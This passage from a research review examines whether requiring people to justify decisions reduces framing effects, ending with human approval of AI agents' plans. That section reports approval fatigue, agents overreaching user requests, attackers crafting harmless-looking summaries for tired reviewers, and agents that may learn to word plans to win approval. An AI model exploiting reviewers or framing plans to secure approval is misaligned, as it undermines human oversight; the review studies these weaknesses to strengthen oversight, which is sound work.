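and the moderation is therefore 76.3*b* − 13.8*a*. It is zero when *b* is about 0.18*a*. One person who adopts the argument in the frame cancels out the benefit from between five and six people who fill in the missing half. Even if half of all accountable people did the extra work, F would not fall if another 9% simply repeated what they had read. Nobody has measured these shares, and few people follow a frame so completely. But the calculation shows how a demand for reasons could improve the thinking of most people and leave the framing effect unchanged or larger.

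The balance between the two groups should depend on the task. Having to give reasons is most likely to amplify the framing effect among people who find the options about equally good, since those who already strongly prefer one programme have little need for the argument in the frame. Amplification is also more likely when the description is sparse, for the reasons Igou and Bless give, and when people have to support only the option they choose. Listing arguments for the other option first should counteract the amplification.

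The audience also matters, in a way it didn't in the decoy experiments, where students could assume that any reader of their essays would see the same three options. An official defending a framed choice may face a committee that has read her own briefing paper, or one that has read a newspaper report about 400 deaths. "It saves 200 people" is a safe answer to the first committee but invites a hostile question from the second. An experimenter could give each participant a single description, announce an interview, and tell half of them that the interviewer has read about the same programmes in a different source. If people choose whatever is easiest to defend, F should be smaller in that half.

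## Accountability in professional and repeated decisions

Most participants in these experiments were students who answered a few hypothetical problems in a single session. Financial advisers and hospital managers make similar choices for years, knowing that a client, a superior or a court may later ask about any of those choices. This experience might have taught them to look past the wording of a proposal, or only which reasons their audiences accept.

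### Framing among people who decide for a living

*(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments in which 1,337 people in Norway answered framing problems. Three of the experiments adapted the disease problem to the participants' own work. Everyone saw both frames in random order and rated their preference each time from 1 (strongly prefer the safe option) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one).

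| Participants | Number | Decision | Mean, gain frame | Mean, loss frame | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers at a trade union | 271 | Pension investment | 3.16 | 3.48 | .024 |
| Mainly leaders in local government | 237 | Layoffs | 4.30 | 4.70 | .005 |
| Mainly leaders at a hospital | 239 | Layoffs | 4.11 | 4.44 | .002 |
| Employees and leaders from many organisations | 590 | Salary negotiation | 3.28 | 3.61 | < .001 |

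The loss frame made people more willing to gamble in every sample, but only by about a third of a point, or 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations. The effect for the disease problem was 0.60 standard deviations in the large replication by Klein and colleagues. Professionals may be less susceptible than other people, but the design could also explain much of the gap. When LeBoeuf and Shafir's students answered the disease problem twice, the framing effect across both answers was less than half as large as in the first answers alone. If the second description reduced the effect as much in Norway, the first ratings would have differed by 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations.

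Mayiwar also reports Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They range from 0.43 to 1.74, where 1 favours neither, but these are roughly the values one gets by treating the two ratings as if they came from different people. Pairing each person's ratings under the same assumptions still gives a factor of about 1 for the financial advisers, but gives between 3 and 9 for the two groups of leaders and around 10,000 for the large general sample. There is little doubt that the effect exists among working people, though it is small.

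In these experiments, Mayiwar varied whom the decision was for but did not ask anyone to justify a choice. Half of the participants chose for themselves, and the rest for a client or a colleague. Choosing for someone else might make people feel more answerable, but it did not significantly change the framing effect in any of the four samples. The experiments were too small to exclude a moderate change, as Mayiwar acknowledges. Even in the largest one, the difference in framing effect between the two groups has a margin of error of about 0.26 points, so choosing for a colleague could have halved the effect without producing a statistically significant difference.

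The financial advisers are the most interesting group because they choose for clients every day. They reported relying less on intuition when choosing for a client than for themselves (5.01 against 5.74 on a nine-point scale, p = .003). The published correlations nevertheless imply a larger framing effect when they chose for clients (about 0.6 points) than for themselves (about 0.1), the opposite of what we would expect if intuition produces framing effects. Chance could explain the difference (p = .077), but there is no sign that professional caution reduced the framing effect for clients. The advisers were more cautious for clients than for themselves only in the gain frame, perhaps because a guaranteed gain is the easiest choice to defend to a client.

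A real audience may even reward people for following the frame. Mayiwar cites Dorison and Heller (2022), who found that people trust decision-makers more, and consider them better leaders, when their choices respond to framing. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thought include an audience that wants an accurate answer. If a manager has learned instead that her staff prefer someone who protects gains and takes risks to avoid losses, answering to them could strengthen the framing effect.

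To test whether accountability weakens framing among professionals, an experimenter would have to tell some of them, but not others, that they will be interviewed. If the framing effect were 0.33 points, as in Mayiwar's general sample, detecting a fall by half, to about 0.17, would take nearly 1,500 people in each group, or about 3,000 in all. Few employers could supply so many. A one-page problem shown to each person in only one frame would probably produce a larger effect to start with, but it would still need large numbers, for the same reasons as with students.

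Professionals also make many decisions in groups, where colleagues can question each other's reasons before anyone outside does. Milch found that existing groups were about as susceptible to framing as individuals in a risky choice, which suggests that this questioning doesn't help much. This is probably because members have usually read the same briefing paper. If they know only that a programme saves 200 lives, they can argue at length without anyone mentioning the 400 deaths. A member who has read a different description could help the discussion more than several who argue well.

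### Regulators and the order of evidence

The experiment with regulators and lawyers in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* tested how the order of information, rather than its framing, influences judgment. All participants read the same 18 items about the bankrupt organisation, in different orders. Among the 86 students and 77 professional regulators, those who read the incriminating items last thought mismanagement more likely than the others did (p = .013). This recency bias was, if anything, slightly stronger among the regulators.

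Students made about twice as many factual mistakes as the regulators, and only 8% of students made none, compared with almost half of the regulators. Training and experience may have made the regulators more accurate about what they had read without making them less sensitive to how it was arranged, but the comparison can't establish this, because the groups differ in many other ways and the regulators were more familiar with the task. It does show that people can remember a file correctly and still let its arrangement influence their verdicts.

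The article's results don't support its abstract's claim that accountability removed the recency bias. The article compares the orders of evidence only for the students and regulators, on whom the notice of accountability had no detectable effect. The lawyers did take the notice seriously, but the article reports no test of whether the order of evidence mattered less for them.

### Judging the method or the result

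Employers can hold people accountable for how they decide or for how their decisions turn out, and Patil and colleagues set out the arguments for each. Under process accountability, people answer for something they can control and learn what good practice looks like. They also have less reason to panic, because they are safe from blame as long as they can defend their procedure. Outcome accountability requires people to be right without showing them how. It rewards luck and may add enough stress to make thinking more rigid. But it also gives people a reason to abandon a procedure that doesn't work, whereas process accountability lets them follow a bad one faithfully and use it as an excuse.

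In laboratory experiments, process accountability has mostly worked better than outcome accountability. For example, it has made people less inclined to keep investing in failing projects and better at judging how likely they are to be right. But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to organisations. Experimenters usually don't tell people which procedures the audience approves of, and this uncertainty encourages self-criticism. Employees normally know the approved procedure and can just conform to it. Experimenters may also have shown more respect to people who answered for their process. These people usually expected an interview about their thinking, while many of those who answered for outcomes were only offered a bonus or compared with a statistical model.

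Outcome accountability has a more basic weakness for framing, because nobody can detect the mistake from the results. In the disease problem, an average of 400 people die under either programme. An official who always chooses the sure option when outcomes are worded as gains and the gamble when they are worded as losses will, in the long run, do exactly as well as one who ignores the wording.

Results are informative only if one option is worse on average. Suppose the gamble saves everyone one time in four instead of one time in three, so that an average of 450 people die instead of 400. A loss frame that leads an official to gamble then causes 50 extra deaths on average. But a single gamble ends in either no deaths or 600, with a standard deviation of about 260. She would need around (2 × 260 / 50)² ≈ 108 gambles before the average of 50 extra deaths amounted to two standard errors. Few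 officials make that many comparable decisions, and even fewer learn how all of them turned out.

Process accountability could help sooner, provided the approved process addresses how the options are worded. For example, a supervisor might check that the official has recorded both how many people would be saved and how many would die under each programme. If the form requires only the "expected benefits", an official can follow the procedure fully by copying out the gain frame.

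### Ten months of forecasts

Forecasters make enough decisions to learn from their results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 of them through a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Over ten months, the forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. They could write reasons for their forecasts and revise the forecasts at any time.

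Everyone first took 90 minutes of training in good forecasting practice, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of accountability. The outcome group answered only for accuracy. The process group answered for their method. Half of their score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. A hybrid group answered equally for accuracy and method.

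The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance that an event will occur, and 25% that it won't, scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it occurs. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. The table gives the scores of each group's average forecast. The third column shows what probability someone would have to assign to the correct answer on every question, if each had two possible answers, to get the same score.

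| Accountable for | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The outcome group did best, though not by much. Among individuals, it beat the process group by only 0.018 points, and the difference disappeared on another measure of accuracy. Individual forecasters in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, and the outcome group did better on later ones. An hour-long laboratory experiment would probably have missed this difference.

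Part of the outcome group's advantage may come from feedback. Its members received an accuracy score whenever the answer to a question became known, about three times a month. People in the process group could also see what had happened, but they received monthly process scores and didn't get their accuracy scores until after the tournament. Telling people their scores may have helped as much as holding them responsible for accuracy. The process group's targets may also have been poor, although forecasters who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate under all three kinds of accountability. Perhaps diligent people both follow guidelines and forecast well, in which case pressing others to follow the guidelines would help less than this correlation suggests.

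Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters who answered for outcomes with others who had no accountability, and found a large difference (0.282 against 0.411). The comparison is weak because those without accountability received neither training nor feedback, and the researchers say that the groups were not well matched. Feedback could explain the gap, but training is unlikely to, because forecasters accountable for outcomes did just as well without it.

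The process group wrote more persuasive reasons than the outcome group. Other forecasters, who read the reasons without seeing the probabilities they supported, changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of readings of the process group's reasons and 8.2% of readings of the outcome group's. These changes improved the reader's accuracy 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the reasons. But the people who wrote the most convincing reasons did not make the best forecasts, so an employer who judges staff by their written justifications may be selecting for good writing as much as for good judgment.

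### Justifying a few judgments out of many

Someone who makes hundreds of decisions can't explain every one, so a supervisor might ask for reasons on a random few. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, tested this kind of spot check with a task that has right answers. People estimated how poisonous invented bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. They made 250 estimates and learned the correct value after each one. For 20 of these, chosen at random, the justification group had to explain their estimate well enough for someone else to reproduce it.

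In the first experiment, with 144 people, the bugs' features combined in a complicated way, so remembering similar bugs worked best. Hoffmann and colleagues expected that having to explain would push people towards working out a rule and make them less accurate. In the second, with 110 people, each feature added a fixed amount of poison, so the researchers expected having to explain to make people more accurate. Neither prediction came true. In the second experiment, the average error on new bugs was 6.2 points for people who had justified their estimates and 5.8 for those who hadn't. The justification group was no more likely to use a rule in either experiment.

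People who had to justify an estimate became slightly less confident in it, by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, but their confidence recovered by the next trial. Having to justify an estimate didn't show them how to make a better one. Most of what they wrote was superficial, and the quality of their explanations was practically unrelated to their accuracy.

These results contradict earlier experiments by De Langhe and colleagues (2011), in which process accountability improved accuracy on the simpler kind of task. But those experiments compared process accountability with outcome accountability, while Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with no accountability. Hoffmann's team suggests that outcome accountability may have reduced accuracy in the earlier experiments, and that process accountability did not improve it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where outcome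 accountability did best, unless the benefits of outcome accountability appear only after months of practice.

A more charitable reading is that the spot check was too weak. Only 8% of estimates needed an explanation, and no one had to face an interviewer. Everyone also earned money for accuracy and saw the right answer each time, so giving reasons could add little. Framing problems have no right answer to show people, so giving reasons could help more, but people also can't tell whether their reasons are good.

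### Adding a cue

People who don't know what is wrong with their choices may just defend them when asked for reasons. An online experiment at the University of Ljubljana tested whether a piece of information could change that. The participants, 118 students of accounting, finance and management, first made anonymous choices between a sum of money now and €40 after a delay of one month to a year. They also chose between a certain sum and a chance of €40. The immediate or certain sum started at €40 and fell in steps of €2 until the student preferred the alternative. Many gave up a lot of money to avoid waiting or taking a risk.

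All the students then made the choices again and had to justify them in writing to the experiment's supervisor. Fifty-five of them also saw the rate of return implied by their earlier answers. For instance, someone who takes €26 now instead of €40 in a month turns down a one-month return of 53.8%. The other 63 students were not shown these rates.

Having to justify their choices had no detectable effect on how students without the cue responded to delays (p = .380) or risks (p = .902). Students with the cue became more patient (p < .001) and less averse to risk (p = .007). In the second round, the two groups differed significantly on both measures, though the evidence was not overwhelming (p = .028 and .033). Students without the cue tended to defend their choices by saying they liked certainty or wanted the money soon, while those with the cue more often mentioned rates of return.

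The cue showed students a consequence of their own choices without telling them what a sensible rate would be, and they could guess that a supervisor would find 53.8% a month excessive. Under Simonson and Nye's theory, accountability should help in such a case. However, everyone who saw the cue also had to justify their choices, so the cue might have worked just as well alone.

An equivalent cue for framing would state the consequence that the description leaves out. An official who has chosen the sure programme because it saves 200 people could be told, before she writes her reasons, that her choice leaves 400 dead. That might well reduce F, but DeKay's complete descriptions also reduced it among people who were not accountable to anyone. To learn whether accountability adds anything, an experimenter would need four groups for each frame: the cue alone, accountability alone, both, and neither.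 If the cue works as well without accountability as with it, it would be simpler to improve the description and not ask for reasons.

### When accountability comes and goes

The Ljubljana students chose first without accountability and then with it. The pressure to explain oneself also varies in most jobs. A manager may expect questions about a decision during an audit and none about a similar one six months later. Roddel (2021), in *Does accountability always work?*, describes research by Brittany Solomon, Cindy Muir and Matthew Hall on what happens to the second decision.

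Researchers found that the effect of accountability on repeated decisions depends on whether it applies from the start or is introduced later. For example, a manager choosing between a friend and another subordinate may take care not to favour her friend if she knows she must answer for the choice. Once she is no longer accountable, she tends to reverse herself and favour the friend next time. But if she starts without accountability and favours the friend, she tends to keep doing so even after she becomes accountable.

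According to Solomon and her colleagues, after people suppress a bias, they imagine what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and regret having gone against their own preference. People who indulge a bias often think they made the right decision. An exploratory analysis suggested that they also feel proud of the decision, which may be why they repeat it.

The evidence comes from chief executives of large American companies, Supreme Court justices who returned to similar cases, managers' memories of their own decisions, and hypothetical scenarios. Because these methods differ, the pattern they share is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them. But the studies of real executives and justices can't isolate the effect of accountability as an experiment can, and the studies of managers' memories depend on how people explain themselves in hindsight.

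Solomon and her colleagues studied biases such as political ideology and self-interest, which people are more likely to notice in themselves than a framing effect. The manager knows that she likes her friend, but an official whose choice follows the word "saved" usually doesn't know that the wording influenced her, so she has no preference to suppress and nothing to regret later. The finding that people undo their unbiased decisions when the pressure lifts may therefore not apply to framing. The official could go back to following the wording simply because she no longer bothers to look for what it leaves out.

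The other half of the finding transfers more easily. Someone who has already chosen under one description, without being accountable for the choice, believes her decision was right. If she must later justify a similar choice, she can repeat the first one and bolster it. The Ljubljana students without the cue did much the same, keeping their earlier preferences when they had to explain them. The students with the cue show that late accountability need not fail this way if people also learn something new about their first choice.

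Solomon and her colleagues recommend that organisations keep accountability constant if they rely on it to control bias, and warn against assuming that someone who has been unbiased before will stay so. Constant accountability takes a lot of resources, and random checks are the obvious substitute. They differ from the changes in accountability that Solomon and her colleagues studied because people can't tell in advance which decisions will be checked. Hoffmann's participants faced random checks and did no better, but they had no bias to suppress and got feedback on every trial. An experimenter could give people a long series of framed choices, telling some of them which choices they would have to defend and others only that they would have to defend one in ten. If F fell only for the choices that people expected to defend, the reduction would depend on their knowing in advance which choices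 would be checked.

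## Requiring reasons before an AI plan is approved

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides on a series of steps and carries them out, for example by running commands or moving files. Many agents first show the user a plan and wait for her approval. A company could go further than spot checks and require its staff to write down a reason for every plan they approve. This might make a user judge the plan itself rather than the agent's wording. The aim would be robust approval, meaning approval she would have given under any equivalent description of the plan.

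No experiment appears to have varied both the wording of an AI system's plan and whether people had to justify approving it, so the influence of that requirement on framing effects can only be inferred. The closest evidence comes from studies of how people approve agents' actions, how accountable people handle faulty automated advice, and what people write when they have to explain why they accepted it.

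### How carefully people approve agents' actions

Claude Code is an agent for programmers, made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts asking permission for a single action but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents.

Approval rates alone don't show how carefully people review, because most commands are safe and someone who rejects a plan may only want a detail changed. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this lapse approval fatigue. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which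 blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not risking their own files, so people protecting their own work might do better.

The approval rates limit how much the wording can matter. Suppose an agent words half of its requests one way and half another. If users approve 97% overall, approval of the two wordings can differ by at most 6 points (100% and 94%). If users approve 61%, as they do for plans, the gap could reach 78 points (100% and 22%). A duty to give reasons could therefore reduce framing effects more for plans than for single commands, and users presumably see fewer plans.

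Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise a simulated agent. The agent tried to take 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The second group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% in the first group, judging from Yan's counts. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at the prompt.

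*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approval of individual actions as already under strain and lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative. It also cites a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers could design harmless-looking summaries to exploit tired reviewers. Someone reviewing a plan may therefore be reading wording chosen to mislead them.

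### Accountability and automated advice

People relied too much on automated advice long before language models existed. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a flight simulation with 80 students. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid's instructions contradicted the other instruments, and the students followed the aid 3.92 times on average. They also missed 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Psychologists call this overreliance automation bias. Relying on the aid made some sense, because students who had it still responded correctly to more events overall (about 89%, against 84%).

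Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied accountability in this setting in 2000. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins lists their experiment among those in which accountability improved performance, but says there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) reports that holding airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link among students and pilots. But this may be because conscientious people both feel accountable and check their instruments. If so, an employer can't get people to check more by announcing a review.

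*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The evidence is weak because there were only about 13 students for each combination of reliability and accountability.

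In these tasks, people could catch the aid's mistakes by checking another source, such as a gauge. The description of a framed plan is true, so there is no mistake to catch. The closest equivalent to checking a gauge is subtracting to find the number the description leaves out. For example, a plan that keeps 200 of 600 accounts loses 400.

### Students who had to explain accepting AI suggestions

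*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) is the closest test of written reasons. Students in a university data science course wrote a short research proposal, and a language model gave each of them eight suggestions. By design, four were sound and four were flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with nonexistent references. The main comparison involved 129 students, who accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. Sixty-four of them, chosen at random, also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

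| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Written reasons | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

Students who had to give reasons became better at telling the two kinds of suggestions apart (p < .001). Suspicion alone would have led them to accept fewer of both kinds. Splitting the decision into separate clicks did not have this effect by itself. Among students who could accept everything at once, 32% did so. Among those who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted everything, compared with 16% of those who gave reasons, though the drop to 16% is only borderline significant.

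The reasons were often poor. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most commonly wrote something vague, such as "worth adding". Others applied a general rule, for example that extra evidence is always good. Some repeated the suggestion's stated benefits, such as better flow, without checking whether the suggestion suited their proposal. Someone approving an AI plan could copy a gain frame into her reasons in the same way.

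Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the writing or the extra time helped, and being asked for a reason may have hinted that something was wrong. The result is more relevant to ordinary errors in a plan than to its framing. Students can spot an invented theory by thinking harder or looking it up, so it meets Simonson and Nye's condition for accountability to help, whereas a true but one-sided description does not.

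Experimenters have also asked people to answer questions about a plan instead of giving reasons. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving their verdict, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if one step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

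People who examined assumptions were the least likely to accept flawed work, but the difference was significant only in comparison with those who answered the "what if" questions, not with the control group. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, the odds of an accurate verdict were less than half as high among people who examined assumptions as in the control group (p = .002). Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions about assumptions, but two analyses of the same answers that disagree this sharply are a poor basis for adopting such questions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), by contrast, questions from the AI system made people more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones. The effect probably depends a great deal on the questions and the task.

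### One approval from start to finish

Suppose a fault has damaged 600 customer accounts, which will all be lost unless someone acts. An AI agent proposes to rebuild the database, which has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 accounts and a two-in-three chance of saving none. The alternative is to restore an old backup, which saves exactly 200. The manager can approve the rebuild or tell the agent to use the backup. The agent could just as accurately write that the backup loses 400 accounts, while the rebuild has a one-in-three chance of losing none and a two-in-three chance of losing all 600.

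If managers behaved like LeBoeuf and Shafir's students in the disease problem, 28% would approve the rebuild when they read about accounts kept and 68% when they read about accounts lost, so the agent's choice of description would change the approval rate by 40 points. Both groups could write sensible reasons, and someone checking the forms would find nothing to object to. A manager in the first group might write that the backup guarantees 200 customers their accounts, while a manager in the second might write that only the rebuild offers a chance of losing no accounts.

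These percentages also limit how many approvals can be robust, meaning that the manager would approve the rebuild under both descriptions. At most 28% of managers would do this, so at most 28 of every 68 approvals in the loss frame, or 41%, are robust. The true share could be lower, because some of the 28% might reject the rebuild if they read about losses. With the milder effect that DeKay found for the classic wording, the maximum is about 50%.

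The example probably overstates what a company would see, because framing effects vary with the subject and this decision concerns accounts rather than lives. Many approval screens also show a single plan with two buttons and no stated alternative, which makes them less like the disease problem than this choice between two repairs is.

The agent writes its description before the manager does anything, so requiring her to give reasons doesn't change it. The company could change the description by requiring the agent to include certain figures, such as the number of accounts lost under each option. There is also a risk that if developers train agents to get their plans approved, the agents will learn to include phrases that approvers can easily copy into a box for reasons.

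A duty to give reasons is more likely to help the manager notice the 400 lost accounts if she knows about the duty before she reads the plan.

The duty to give reasons could also change a manager's judgement without making her less dependent on the wording. The rebuild fails two times out of three, and "I chose the option that was certain to save something" is easy to defend afterwards. Suppose that half of the managers who would have approved the rebuild reject it for this reason, whichever description they read. Approvals fall to 14% in the gain frame and 34% in the loss frame. The framing effect, F, halves from 40 points to 20, but at most 14 of every 34 approvals in the loss frame are robust, the same 41% as before. If giving reasons instead moved the two rates towards each other, to 38% and 58%, F would also be 20 points, but the ceiling on the robust share would rise to 66%. A company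 that wants robust approval therefore has to look at both approval rates as well as the difference between them.

If the manager writes her reasons after she has clicked, she will tend to defend her decision. If she writes them first, she may notice a gap in her argument, but the students in Tao and colleagues' study show how easily people write reasons without looking for gaps.

Finally, a reviewer who has read only the agent's description will probably find the manager's argument as natural as she did. Having a reviewer can also make the manager less careful. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI systems that screen job applicants, suggests diffusion of responsibility as one cause of automation bias, because people who share a task with a machine feel less responsible for it. Here the manager can rely on both the agent that prepared the plan and the colleague who will check it.

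### Five ways to ask for reasons

A company could build a demand for reasons into the approval screen in several ways. The wording in the table is invented.

| Design | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Text box after the click | "Approved. Please enter your reason." |
| Notice before reading | "You may have to explain your decision on this plan." |
| Reviewer with unknown views | "Someone from another team, chosen after you decide, will ask you about this decision." |
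| Opposite frame | "The backup keeps 200 accounts and loses 400. The rebuild keeps all 600 or loses all 600." |
| Reasons from the AI | "Suggested reason: the rebuild could avoid any loss. Accept?" |

A text box that appears after the manager clicks to approve is the easiest to add and probably has the least effect. The first time she sees it, she has already decided. By the second day, she makes her decision knowing that she will have to write a little about it. In Sieck and Yates's experiment, students who expected to write about their choice afterwards still showed a framing effect. If she can withdraw her approval while writing, she may occasionally change her mind.

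A notice shown before a manager reads a plan can affect how she reads it. But managers soon stop noticing a banner that appears above every plan, and some participants in accountability experiments have missed even a single notice. The company could show the notice only for plans that are hard to undo. It would then stand out more, but managers would also learn that they can approve the other plans with little scrutiny.

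Tetlock's theory supports using a reviewer whose views the manager doesn't know. This is hard to keep up, because after a few months people know which reviewer hates risk and which one wants the work finished. The company would have to rotate reviewers or draw them from a large pool. The evidence that this helps is also mixed. Connolly and colleagues' students expected an evaluator whose opinions they didn't know, and the decoy swayed them no less. It may matter more that the reviewer has read the opposite description and that the manager knows it.

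Restating the plan in the opposite frame gives the manager the half that the original description left out. In DeKay's sample, where nobody was accountable, the framing effect was less than half as large when the descriptions stated both halves. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) similarly suggests that software for recruiters could show two frames, or at least use the same frame for every candidate. The restatement should come before the manager decides, because people who have answered under one description often repeat that answer under the next.

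Framing also affects language models, and a standard format reduces the effect. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared models' advice on high-stakes decisions when the same probabilities were presented as gains or as losses. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of 6,644 cases, mostly between "uncertain" and a definite answer. In a further test, first putting the probabilities into one standard form cut such changes from 34.2% of cases to 6.7%. Companies that want a second model to check an agent's plans will probably need to standardize the probabilities in those plans first.

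An opposite frame is easy to write when everything in the plan is either kept or lost, because subtracting one amount from the total gives the other. Many plans don't divide this way. "Speeds up the website" and "removes a security check" may be two facts about the same change, but neither can be worked out from the other. For such plans, the closest substitute is a list of reasons against approval. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people relied less on wrong AI predictions when they saw evidence for an alternative than when they saw only explanations supporting the prediction.

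Having the AI write the reasons for its own plan saves the most time but defeats most of the purpose of requiring them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI system's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation than when they were shown alone (p = .03), but the explanations did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate. Tao and colleagues also cite work by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted the views they expressed towards the model's. An agent that has described a plan in terms of losses will probably draft its reasons in the same terms, so the manager's approval will show only that she didn't object.

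Of the five designs, the opposite frame has the most direct evidence behind it, though it doesn't strictly require anyone to give reasons. Requiring reasons could still help if the manager has to use both the kept and lost numbers. For example, she might have to enter on the form how many accounts will be lost under her chosen option and say why that is acceptable. Typing the number would prevent her from skipping it, as she could when reading "200 kept, 400 lost". It is unknown whether this reduces F any further than the restatement alone.

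### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, which apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must make it possible for the people who oversee such a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse what it does, and stop it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A tool that repairs customer accounts would probably not count as high-risk.

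Article 14 does not require anyone to record why they accepted a system's output. Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses. If both people have read the same description, the second probably adds little protection against framing, as in groups that share a briefing paper.

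Article 12 of the Act, a separate rule on record-keeping, concerns logs that the system generates automatically. Such a log could show when the manager approved the rebuild without showing what she had read or why she agreed. A company that wants a record of reasons would have to decide to keep one itself.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The wording of a plan is part of design in this sense. A manager who is fully aware that people trust machines too much can still fail to think of the 400 accounts.

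### What reasons cost and what a record is worth

In Tao and colleagues' study, students who did not accept every suggestion took a median of 297 seconds to make eight decisions when they had to write reasons and 121 seconds when they did not, a difference of about 22 seconds per decision. These figures allow a rough estimate for a manager who handles 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them flawed, and accepts flawed ones at the students' rates. Writing reasons would reduce the number of flawed suggestions she accepts from about 33 to about 21. It would take her around six extra hours, or half an hour for each flawed suggestion avoided. That time is well spent if a flawed suggestion can delete customer accounts, but not if it can only misplace a comma. The time needed to avoid each one is probably longer in practice, because half of the students' suggestions were flawed, and people who rarely come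 across a flaw are likely to check less carefully.

The reasons may also get worse as people tire of writing them. Some of Tao and colleagues' students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, in a single session with only eight decisions. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the measures that did most to stop people following bad AI advice were often the ones they found most frustrating. A company may therefore come under pressure to drop the most effective measures.

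The effect also depends on which decisions require a reason. The students in Tao and colleagues' study had to justify both acceptances and rejections. If a company requires reasons only for approvals, rejecting a plan becomes easier than approving it, and managers will reject some good plans to avoid the writing. Requiring reasons only when someone overrules the agent makes approval easier instead, and would be the worse mistake where people already approve 97% of requests.

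A defender of the requirement could accept all this and still argue that the record is worth having because it lets someone find out later what went wrong. This is partly right. After a failed rebuild, an investigator would want to know whether the manager understood that she might lose all 600 accounts, and a note she wrote beforehand is better evidence than her memory.

However, written reasons can mislead an investigator. Among the students who rejected the invented theory, 18 objected only that it was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it, and just 14 mentioned any factual problem. Counting the rejections would have overestimated how many students had noticed that the theory was invented.

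To detect framing, a company needs to keep the exact description each manager saw, which is more important than the manager's reasons. Suppose the agent describes 200 similar repairs, half in each frame, and different managers decide on them. If 28% approve in one frame and 68% in the other, the company can estimate the 40-point gap to within about 13 points without reading the reasons. It can then use the reasons to count how many of the managers who read about accounts kept also mention the accounts that would be lost.

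The comparison is fair only if the frame is chosen at random, because an agent might otherwise write about losses mainly when the damage is worse. If the company also chose at random which managers had to give reasons, it would be running the missing experiment. It would need as many people as an experiment on the disease problem, from about 700 to almost 2,000 depending on the size of the gap.
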